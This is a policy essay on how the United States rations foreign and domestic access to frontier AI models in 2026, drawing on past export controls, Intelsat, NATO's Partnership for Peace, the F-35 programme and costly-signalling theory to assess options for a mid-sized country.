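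By then the market had also overtaken the thresholds. Engineers had learned to link many ordinary computers into a cluster that worked as one powerful machine. A government advisory committee reported in 1999 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president set for tier 3 in August 2000. None of the parts needed a licence. A centre in India, a tier 3 country, had already built a cluster, although officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said that clusters were harder to run than to assemble. GAO called the system ineffective and recommended that the government consider what military countermeasures it needed, since it could no longer count on keeping such computing power from its rivals.

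The tiers had also failed because exporters at first had to work out for themselves whether a tier 3 buyer was military or civilian. In 1997, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, several machines went without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress responded by making exporters notify the Commerce Department in advance. If any of three other departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Officials had to look at individual sales because they could not tell from the published thresholds who a buyer really was.

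The tier system lasted despite these findings. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) still described countries in tiers. It also described a new unit of measurement and a presidential justification that again fell short of what Congress required.

The AI Diffusion Rule avoided some of these problems. It limited the total computing power that a buyer or country could accumulate, so linking many small machines would not have evaded the limit. It also tied the threshold for model weights to the best open model, which removed the need for a presidential report each time the market moved. However, its chip quotas were fixed amounts of computing power up to 2027, and would have become less generous as data centres elsewhere grew. Because the government dropped the rule before its compliance date, it yielded no evidence on how well these provisions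 would have worked.

### Executive Order 14409

The central category in President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 is the "covered frontier model", a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The order, as published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark for those capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, then sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The order itself contains no numerical threshold and no list of countries. Developers can ask the government whether their model is covered.

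The order asks agencies to design the voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to covered models up to 30 days early and choose trusted partners together with officials. It requires protection for developers' secrets during this period. The stated purposes of early access are secure innovation and stronger defences for critical infrastructure. The order separately tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It does not mention foreign governments as recipients.

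The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that risks could go unexamined if major developers declined to take part or the review was too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems for the review would give attackers a valuable target.

The voluntary framework was due by 1 August. OpenAI had a model ready before then.

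### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June OpenAI introduced three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of customers. It had shown the government the models and its launch plans beforehand. "At their request", in the company's words, it began with a limited preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, described a stricter arrangement in which the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback, and that the list would grow the following week.

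OpenAI agreed to the preview without having found Sol too dangerous to release. In its tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, and OpenAI judged that the model fell short of the company's highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, but accepted the request because this was the surest path to a broad release within weeks. Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, asked the State Department whether the new restrictions contradicted Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains. A representative replied that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible, but did not say whether the coalition's members would get the models.

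Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that it lacked consistent rules and public transparency. A company that fails to get clearance has no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal.

### Gold Eagle and the question of who decides

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme in which government and industry find and repair software flaws. The June order had called for such a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches, and gave it no role in choosing who gets a model. But a CNBC source cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models. The Next Web concluded that the partner lists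 for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed explicit government approval.

The White House denies that it approves releases. An official added that participation is voluntary and that the companies decide the timing and scope of their releases, according to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, a Romanian summary of the CNBC report.

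The official is right about the law, since a developer that released a model without showing it to anyone would not have broken the order. But the reports describe practice, and the GPT-5.6 preview supports them, because OpenAI submitted names and waited. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export law against Anthropic's models, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than advice.

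The extent of the government's control is less clear. Only the highest of Anthropic's cyber tiers involves a review with the government, which suggests that officials focus on the most sensitive users and on models before launch. Neither The Next Web nor Income Magazine names a company that officials turned down. An example of a refusal would show more about who decides than further statements from either side.

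David Sacks, who previously led White House AI policy, objected to the approach for a different reason. On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which matched or beat the leading American models on at least one independent test. Sacks warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if the United States held itself back. Approved lists could then become ineffective, as the computer thresholds did once buyers could build clusters.

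### A framework that few have read

An official confirmed in August that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House then briefed selected companies on it and decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The order did not require publication. Companies that were not invited to a briefing had to guess at the framework's contents.

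The known details come from people at the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the government's 30 days, developers' models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit near-final models rather than early versions. Many companies with less advanced models seemed likely to fall outside the process.

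The framework leaves out open models, so they get no government review, and it explicitly places no restriction on them after release. This is convenient for their developers but fits the security argument poorly, because developers cannot recall an open model once it is released.

In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that had read it were large and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A large developer can therefore prepare its model for the review, while a smaller competitor learns the terms during the process or not at all. The secrecy also affected customers who wanted to be on the list of trusted partners. The Information reported the same month that a place on it had become one of the most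 sought-after privileges in American business, and that there was widespread confusion about the list.

### Where foreign governments stand

As of early December 2026, no foreign government has a publicly defined status in the American system for frontier models.

The nearest thing to an offer came at the G7 summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, days after Washington barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Delegates and the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* quotes a diplomatic source as saying the partners could be countries or companies. The difference matters to governments, because if the partners were companies, a French bank might have had access to the models while the French cyber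 agency did not.

The leaders' joint statement promised closer coordination on advanced AI but did not create the scheme. It also told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess the technology's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, as The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models. Two weeks later the Commerce Department lifted the ban. The allies no longer had an immediate need for an exemption, and they lost an occasion to press for a permanent arrangement.

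Some governments turned to the developers instead. In early July, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Axios that the EU was seeking access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and meanwhile had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Omran Sharaf, the United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister, asked for trusted partners to be included in the process so that countries would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". A. J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere said that governments were joining American initiatives where they could and building alternatives to what they could not get.

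The August framework did not settle the matter, at least in public. Axios's sources could not tell whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and neither the EU nor the United Kingdom commented when Axios asked. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. CNA's account of the White House's 3 December meeting with AI companies does not mention any status for countries.

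The unpublished text may contain such a status, but a government that has not seen it cannot rely on it. The regulations still include the AI Diffusion Rule's list of 18 allies, so Britain and Japan formally hold a favoured position. That position concerns chips and model weights, though, and officials do not enforce the rule that grants it. In practice, a foreign government's access depends on what a developer agrees to provide and on whether Washington objects.

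### What each method does well and badly

Buyers can plan around a published rule. In early 2025 a Polish university could work out that an order for 1,000 chips would need no licence, and a Polish data-centre company could see what it had to build to qualify for more. Publication also makes mistakes easier to find. Because the 28,000 MTOPS limit and the 70,000 MTOPS clusters were both public, GAO could show that the computer controls were failing. Outsiders cannot check the NSA's benchmark this way, so they cannot tell whether it covers the right models.

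Published tiers are not necessarily more stable. A press release ended the AI Diffusion Rule in practice after four months, and the thresholds for computers rose so often that a buyer who was refused could expect to be approved later. A published list also has to treat very different buyers alike, and it shows some friendly countries that they rank below others. Washington suffered some of that diplomatic damage in 2025 without getting any benefit from the controls.

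Discretion suits a technology that changes with each release. A new model's hacking ability may surprise even its developer. Writing a regulation takes months, whereas OpenAI and the government arranged the GPT-5.6 preview around an imminent launch. There is also a case for keeping part of the process secret. A developer that knew the exact test could train its model to fall just short of the threshold, and a detailed description of it might help attackers. Officials can also favour one ally without announcing that they have passed over another.

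These advantages go mainly to officials and the few developers in regular contact with them. In 2025, Country B, the mid-sized state in the hypothetical case, could have read that it was in the middle group and that an agreement with Washington would double its chip quota. In 2026, B's government can't find out whether it is eligible to be a trusted partner, what would make it eligible or which office to ask. If a developer refuses B's cyber agency, B can't tell whether the company doubted the agency's security or the White House objected, and the two problems need different remedies. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect, which is a concern when listed customers gain a lead over unlisted competitors.

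The government could keep the test secret and still publish the terms for partners. The AI Diffusion Rule took this approach to validated end users. BIS published the standards, judged each applicant individually and, for universal status, aimed to decide on a complete application within 30 days. Executive Order 14409 classifies only the benchmark, so the White House could state who may become a trusted partner, whether foreign governments are eligible, and how to apply, without disclosing anything about the models it tests.

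## Partnership-style and membership-style tiers

No foreign government has a published status in the American system for frontier models, so a state that wants dependable access has to choose between asking for a partnership-style tier and a membership-style tier, which differ on six points.

| Point | Partnership-style tier | Membership-style tier |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on admission | The provider, case by case | The existing members, under common rules |
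| What the recipient may do | What its own agreement allows | What the rules allow all members of its class |
| What it must give up | Whatever the provider asks of it | Money, and some freedom to act outside the body |
| Whether it votes | No, though the provider may consult it | Yes, often in proportion to its contribution or use |
| Who can end the arrangement | The provider, largely as it sees fit | The members, by an agreed procedure |
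| What outsiders get | Whatever each can negotiate | Whatever the members choose to offer |

Real arrangements seldom match one column on all six points, as three older ones show.

### Partnership for Peace

NATO launched Partnership for Peace in January 1994. Poland and other former Soviet satellites wanted to join the alliance, whose members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The existing members were not ready to extend that guarantee, and many worried about Russia's reaction. The partnership let NATO start military cooperation with these countries at once while leaving the question of membership open.

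NATO invited almost every state in Europe and the former Soviet Union to join its Partnership for Peace. Each partner signed the same short framework document and then agreed an individual programme, choosing activities such as joint exercises, officer training or preparation for peacekeeping. Partners promised to make their defence budgets more open, keep their armed forces under democratic control and prepare them to work alongside NATO's. They had no vote in the alliance. NATO would consult with any partner that saw a direct threat to its territory, independence or security, but had no duty to defend it.

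Romania signed about two weeks after the launch, and 23 states, including Russia, had joined by the end of the year. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic became full members of NATO only in March 1999, after every existing member had ratified their accession.

The missing guarantee mattered in August 2008, when Russian troops entered Georgia. Georgia had been a NATO partner for 14 years, and four months earlier NATO had promised that it and Ukraine would one day become members. The allies condemned the invasion and suspended regular meetings with Russia, but none of them fought, and the partnership did not require them to.

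For foreign users of American AI even a duty to consult would be an improvement, since no published arrangement contains one.

### Intelsat

In 1964 the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements creating the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), through which they would jointly own and run a global satellite system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar 2025) presents it as proof that allies can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance.

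Members put in capital and paid for the capacity they used. In exchange, they got satellite service, a return on their capital, free access to the project's inventions and technical data, and the right to run their own ground stations. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system and bought satellites from competing firms. A member's companies received contracts in proportion to its investment only if their price and quality were competitive.

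Votes depended on use, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1%, and a limit on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Washington could therefore block any decision, but the fourteen most important kinds needed another 12.5% of the votes as well, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay such a decision but could not stop it if those three sided with Washington. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

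The United States had the technology to act alone and faced little foreign pressure to share. It chose a joint system because it wanted to win influence in developing countries at the Soviet Union's expense, and imposing its own system would have undermined that aim. It also needed other countries to build or permit ground stations.

The United States promised to renegotiate in exchange for early control of Intelsat. The final agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979 and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems. American negotiators had expected to lose influence and had tried to prolong the interim period as much as possible, but the United States kept its promise. The treaty had obliged it to convene the talks, and by then the system depended on the continued cooperation of its users.

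Intelsat stayed open to new members, and the rival system that the Soviet Union set up in 1971 remained small. But membership did not protect the poorer members permanently. By the 1990s, regional systems and fibre-optic cables had taken much of Intelsat's business, and the end of the Cold War had removed Washington's main reason for supporting it. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### The F-35 programme

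The American-led Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35, sorted its foreign partners into levels by how much they paid towards development. Britain, the only Level 1 partner, contributed about $2 billion. Italy, with about $1 billion, and the Netherlands, with about $800 million, joined at Level 2. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey paid between roughly $110 million and $175 million each for Level 3. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), the levels also reflected how much technology a partner received, how far its companies could bid for subcontracts and how early it got the aircraft.

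Partners helped run the programme. Later customers such as Japan, Belgium and Poland bought the aircraft through ordinary American arms sales and had no say in running it. But they avoided the early risks of a programme that, as Belfield observes, became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

The F-35 programme's partnership levels did not determine every term of access. In 2009 American officials said that no partner, including Britain, would receive the aircraft's software source code. Israel never became a full partner, yet it negotiated the right to fit its own electronic-warfare equipment. Washington removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 despite its payments as a partner. The programme resembled a membership-style tier in its handling of admission, money and industrial work, but it was partnership-style in that Washington could end a partner's participation.

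### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill applies the satellite model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He describes the paper as unfinished and almost certainly wrong in its details.

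The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would stop frontier training outside the project, although the draft treaty only requires the project's approval and oversight for any training run above 10^27 computing operations. Companies and other governments could join later by buying shares.

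The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Later members could buy 23%, and 10% would go to countries in good standing. Votes would be proportional to equity, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Four of the other founders could therefore block a major decision, and no coalition could pass one without the United States.

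This protection depends heavily on the rule about founders, which the draft treaty leaves out. If companies bought all the shares on offer and countries outside the project had no vote, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 voting shares (78%), enough to reach two-thirds by itself.

Non-member countries that refrained from unapproved frontier training and from attacks on members would get cheap but restricted access to the models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI against their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill leaves Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join later.

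The most serious problem is that the United States might obey the voting rules only until the project succeeded. Half of the computing power would be on American soil, and a government that controlled superhuman AI might see no reason to accept losing a vote. MacAskill proposes physical safeguards. The leaders of every founding member would have kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, which nobody could unlock without two-thirds of the founders. He adds the condition "if technically feasible". Even then, a kill switch could not recover weights that someone had already copied.

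MacAskill also argues that allies should compare his plan with an American project over which they have no influence. This argument is good if Washington is about to build AGI alone, but weaker if the alternative is several regulated private developers, since merging them into one project would concentrate power. He lists this risk among his main doubts.

### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes four institutions that could develop over years or decades. Governments would first regulate large training runs at home. An International AI Agency would then set common safeguards and check whether countries followed them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, exporting countries would sell large numbers of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Finally, the United States, its allies and leading companies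 would train frontier models in a joint project, which might require members to take part in the chip agreement.

Belfield makes chips the reward because a few companies in friendly countries control their production. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each sensitive nuclear good has between 6 and 59. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, so a country that broke the rules could not rely on its stockpile for long. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government issued four months after Belfield's paper, used access to chips in a similar way, but it held recipients to American standards and created no common agency for them to join.

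The joint project would give its members less say than its name suggests. Belfield considers unanimity, one vote per state and votes weighted by contribution, but thinks Washington would fear deadlock or being outvoted under all three. He expects the United States to make the decisions and the other members to be notified and consulted, and to be free to withdraw. States could therefore spend billions and still be in a partnership-style tier, as defined here. Belfield argues that Washington would need to keep most participants content, because they could take their money, talent and chip-making capacity elsewhere. He admits that an allied project without the United States would be a poor second choice, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection.

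Members could send requests to the project's models through a central service, or a licensed body in each country could hold the weights under supervision, much as nuclear power stations receive enriched fuel that others have produced.

Critics could object that a few chip-exporting states would decide which others may have a powerful technology. Many countries make the same complaint about the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Belfield acknowledges the problem and points out that chip controls already exist, have support from both American parties and will probably remain. Under his proposed agreement, excluded states would at least know how to regain access.

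That is a fair reply for a mid-sized country with sound regulation, but it means less to China, which Belfield expects the agency to leave out at first. Some wealthy importers may also see no need for the agency. Belfield thought in 2024 that the United Arab Emirates might resent limits on its access because it lacked effective frontier AI regulation. By November 2026 the UAE was signing declarations with Washington as a trusted supply-chain partner, without any such agency to certify it.

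Belfield's whole scheme also depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress. If developers found much more efficient ways to train models, control over chips would become less effective, as the computer thresholds of the 1990s did.

### The bridge-power project

The *Blueprint* from the Paris Peace Forum and the Oxford Martin School recommends that mid-sized states build models together. It warns that anyone who buys access can lose it, that open models lag behind, and that national developers are expensive, duplicate one another's work and still fall short.

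The proposal leaves much of the constitution to the founders. It suggests a few core research centres, oversight by member states and managers independent enough to act quickly. States could join as founding members or as research partners, and licensing rights could depend on how much money, computing power, data or talent each contributed. Members would have guaranteed access to what they built. Of the AI designs discussed here, this one comes closest to a membership-style tier, because no single state would start with a majority and no outside developer would own the model.

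It also starts from the weakest position, because in October 2025 the other G7 countries together had about 7% as much AI computing power as the United States. The *Blueprint*'s case rests on new capacity, including five EU "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, and on research talent. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 work in or come from countries other than the United States and China.

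Estimates of the cost vary widely. The *Blueprint* projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who favours such a project, told Reed in an interview that the total would be about $500 billion over four years. Leicht's figure is the better guide to what governments would have to promise, because the *Blueprint* covers only one run and one cluster, while a developer that wants to stay at the frontier pays for many experiments and repeated construction.

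Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay $500 billion to reach the frontier late. The *Blueprint* cites DeepSeek and Mistral, a Chinese and a French developer that came near the frontier with less money. It adds that a model slightly behind the best would still improve members' bargaining position, and that the talent, data and infrastructure would be useful even if the project fell short. The last point justifies some spending but not necessarily that much, because governments could buy research centres and data for far less.

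Using open models would be cheaper. The *Blueprint* warns against relying on them because licences can restrict their use and because governments will probably stop the release of open models that become dangerous. The United States has so far chosen not to restrict open models in its August framework. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends instead that mid-sized states concentrate on adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This would bring benefits sooner, but it assumes that someone will keep supplying the models.

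The partnership would still depend partly on the United States after building its own model. According to a note in the *Blueprint*, the plan assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of which American companies sell, and reducing this dependence would need a separate investment in semiconductors. The US government could no longer switch off the finished model, but it could make the next one much harder to train by restricting chip sales.

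### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The original *Pax Silica Declaration* lists frontier models among the areas for cooperation. Its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The declaration sets no date for this, does not define "trusted partners", and creates no vote or complaints procedure. *AI Conscious Dependence* (Amigo, 2026) summarises the original logic as "market access for all, frontier access for allies".

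The Pax Silica coalition grew from 9 signatories to 24 in June 2026, according to Amigo. On 25 June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported on the summit that welcomed the new members, including the EU and Germany. The American ban on foreign use of Anthropic's newest models was then in its second week, so governments were joining an American AI coalition while their citizens could not use two leading American models.

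Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, did not answer The National's questions about Anthropic, but said Washington was carefully managing the release of its most advanced models so that friends and partners would not be attacked in unintended ways. His reason explains a delay for everyone better than it explains a rule based on nationality, which also kept the models from people who would have used them to defend those partners.

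On 15 November ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed on broad definitions of the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure behind AI and called protecting them a shared endeavour. They also decided to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs, and AI security and resilience. The text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, by which some participants mean "artificial intelligence", according to a footnote.

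The preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but no signatory commits to providing it. Business Today reported that Helberg expected the agreement to help participants share information on where their supply chains need diversifying. Common definitions and working groups are a small step towards a membership-style body. Neither the EU nor the Netherlands was among the ten.

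Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America defends the coalition's loose structure in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. He notes that critics find the coalition non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but argues that a "hub-and-spoke" system, in which Washington makes a separate agreement with each partner, can draw on each partner's strengths, such as refining minerals or making chips. He also warns that the coalition will fail to keep countries away from Chinese technology if partners see no clear benefits, and he found few tangible results by mid-2026. Access to models is an obvious benefit, and Washington could offer it without turning Pax Silica into a treaty organisation.

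### Speed, protection and secrecy

Partnership-style tiers suit a technology that changes every few months. Partners in Anthropic's restricted schemes received three successive Mythos models between April and November 2026. Intelsat, a membership organisation, took two years to set up, from the American law of 1962 to the agreements of 1964, and Hadshar considers that fast. That speed was possible because the United States was in a hurry, a small group negotiated, and the hardest questions could be left for later. A membership agreement for AI would have to cover whichever model was current, since any model named at the start of the talks would be obsolete by the end.

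Membership, the slower design, protects recipients only if the provider needs them. The United States kept its bargain over satellites partly because a global system was useless without other countries' ground stations. For AI, it needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Hadshar argues that this gives allies more bargaining power than they had in the 1960s, though it may also make them hold out longer for a better deal. States without such assets have much less to bargain with, so the countries most exposed to a sudden loss of access are the least likely to get a membership that would prevent it.

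Adding members also creates a security risk, because more people could steal the weights or pass on secrets. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British citizen who spied for the Soviet Union inside the American atomic bomb project. To reduce this risk, Belfield would place the joint project's computers in the United States under American guard, but the other members would then depend on Washington for physical access to a model they had helped pay for. Splitting the keys among the founders, as MacAskill suggests, would restore some of their power, but only if it works technically and the United States agrees to it. Partnership-style access raises this problem less sharply, because the recipient never expects to hold the weights.

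Membership also tends to draw a harder line against outsiders. Partnership for Peace could admit Russia because it promised little, whereas MacAskill's project would expel uncooperative states from all AI trade. But loose coalitions provoke resentment too. Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, responded to the San Francisco Declaration by criticising "exclusive groupings". Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) described the signatories as building an "exclusive small circle". The United States therefore drew some of the diplomatic backlash that an exclusive club would, while its partners still had no assured access to models.

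Some protections do not require a full membership body. A provider could adopt Partnership for Peace's duty to consult and add a notice period before any withdrawal, except in emergencies. It could also follow Intelsat and sign interim terms quickly, with a fixed date for negotiating permanent ones.

Such terms might be worth more to Country B than the governing board seat it has been offered for "later". Under MacAskill's rules, a country needs more than 1% of the investment to join the board. If B bought 2%, it would hear the discussions and could vote, but the United States could still settle every ordinary decision without it. Six months' notice before a shutdown would give B's hospitals and power companies time to move to another model.

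## What a conditional offer tells the other side

Country B's government could also learn something from the provider's willingness to sign a notice clause, because a provider that planned to use B's dependence as leverage would be reluctant to give up the power to cut access overnight. An offer is evidence that a provider intends to keep its word whenever providers with that intention are more likely to make the offer than those without it.

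### Cheap talk and costly signals

A press release about lasting friendship with B is not evidence of which kind of provider issued it, because both kinds would. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a message can be informative if it is harder for some senders to send than for others. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. A degree is therefore evidence of ability, even if the courses taught nothing useful. A fee that all applicants could pay equally easily would not be.

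The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a commitment costly. They can sink costs by spending money now, for instance on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them only if they fail to follow through, typically making a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this carries a greater risk of war, since a leader who would be punished for backing down may end up fighting. Fearon concedes that the model's logic against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case.

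A provider sinks costs if it trains B's engineers at its own expense before B does anything in return. It ties its hands if it signs a contract that requires it to pay compensation for cutting access without notice. The training is evidence that the provider is serious now, but the provider can still leave later. The contract also makes it more expensive for the provider to cut access without notice, so B has some protection even if it has misjudged the provider's character. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, likewise separates signalling from commitment as two ways institutions influence states.

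### Should Country B accept?

Suppose B's officials think there is a 40% chance that their provider is trustworthy, meaning it will keep its promises and not exploit B's dependence. They consider two versions of the offer. The first costs the provider nothing, because it can withdraw at any time without penalty. Under the second, the provider pays for the installation and owes compensation if it withdraws without cause. A trustworthy provider expects to keep its word, so it makes each offer 90% of the time. An untrustworthy provider makes the first offer just as often but the second only 30% of the time.

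Bayes' rule gives the confidence that B should have after receiving an offer. Out of 100 such providers, 40 are trustworthy and 60 are not. In the costless case, 36 of the trustworthy ones and 54 of the others make the offer. B knows only that it is dealing with one of these 90, and 36 out of 90 is 40%, exactly where it started. In the costly case, 36 trustworthy providers and 18 untrustworthy ones make the offer, and 36 out of 54 is 67%. As a formula:

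P(trustworthy | costly offer) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.67

B's decision also depends on what it could gain or lose. Suppose relying on a trustworthy provider is worth 10 to B, relying on an untrustworthy one is worth −12, and declining is worth 0. If p is B's confidence that the provider is trustworthy, accepting has a higher expected value than declining when 10p − 12(1 − p) is above zero, or when p exceeds 12/22, about 55%.

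| | Costless offer | Costly offer |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy provider makes it | 90% | 90% |
| Untrustworthy provider makes it | 90% | 30% |
| B's confidence before the offer | 40% | 40% |
| B's confidence after the offer | 40% | 67% |
| Average result if B accepts | −3.2 | +2.7 |
| B's best decision | Decline | Accept |

The cost need not deter every untrustworthy provider. With these numbers, B should accept the costly offer as long as untrustworthy providers make it less than half the time. B's starting confidence matters more. If it were below about 29%, B should decline even the costly offer. A provider with a record of sudden withdrawals therefore has to make a costlier offer to be believed.

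Hedging can partly replace trust. If an open-weight backup cut B's possible loss from 12 to 6, B would need only 37.5% confidence and could accept even the costless offer. B would gain only 0.4 on average, so the backup would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that. With the costly offer, the same backup would be worth up to 2, because there is still a one-in-three chance that the provider is untrustworthy.

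B's officials will find the 30% hardest to estimate. The size of an offer doesn't by itself distinguish the two kinds of provider. Anthropic's $100 million in Glasswing credits and OpenAI's $1 billion in subsidised security help are real spending, but a company that planned to raise its prices once customers depended on it might spend as much. B would learn more from a term that would be expensive only for a provider planning to misuse its position, such as compensation for withdrawal without cause.

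### Four kinds of cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's sunk costs and tied-hands costs. It classifies the four by when the sender incurs them and whether the final cost depends on the sender keeping its word. The sender incurs sunk costs upfront and can't recover them. Tied-hands costs come later, and only if the sender breaks its word. Installment costs also come later, but they come whether or not the sender keeps its word, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. The sender incurs reducible costs upfront but can recover them by keeping its word.

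Quek tested all four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat cost X 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. In the table below, the second column applies each kind of cost to Country B's provider, and the other columns give the participants' average ratings.

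| Kind of cost | What it could mean for Country B | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | The provider trains B's engineers at its own expense | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | The provider owes compensation if it cuts access without notice | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | The provider commits itself to funding a support office in B for ten years | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
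| Reducible | The provider pays a deposit and gets it back when it delivers the third stage | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

In the first three cases, a small cost did not make the threat more credible. Ratings fell slightly, but the drop could have been due to chance. Quek relates this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs did make the threat more credible. For installment costs, the difference in credibility between a cost of 0 and a cost of 10 could have been due to chance, which fits the idea that people discount future costs. Only reducible costs raised credibility at every step.

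There is little evidence that a modest refundable deposit would do more for a provider's credibility than a modest gift. Quek's respondents judged a threat of war, not a promise of access. They also rated the four costless threats from 3.11 to 4.45, although these differed only in wording, so the wording affected their answers. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows.

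Dan Reiter (2025) raises a broader objection in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. Drawing mainly on Cold War crises, Reiter argues that governments avoid binding commitments, which could drag them into the wrong war, and prefer promises that leave them a way out. American providers behave much the same way, as the withdrawal terms of Anthropic and the Commerce Department show.

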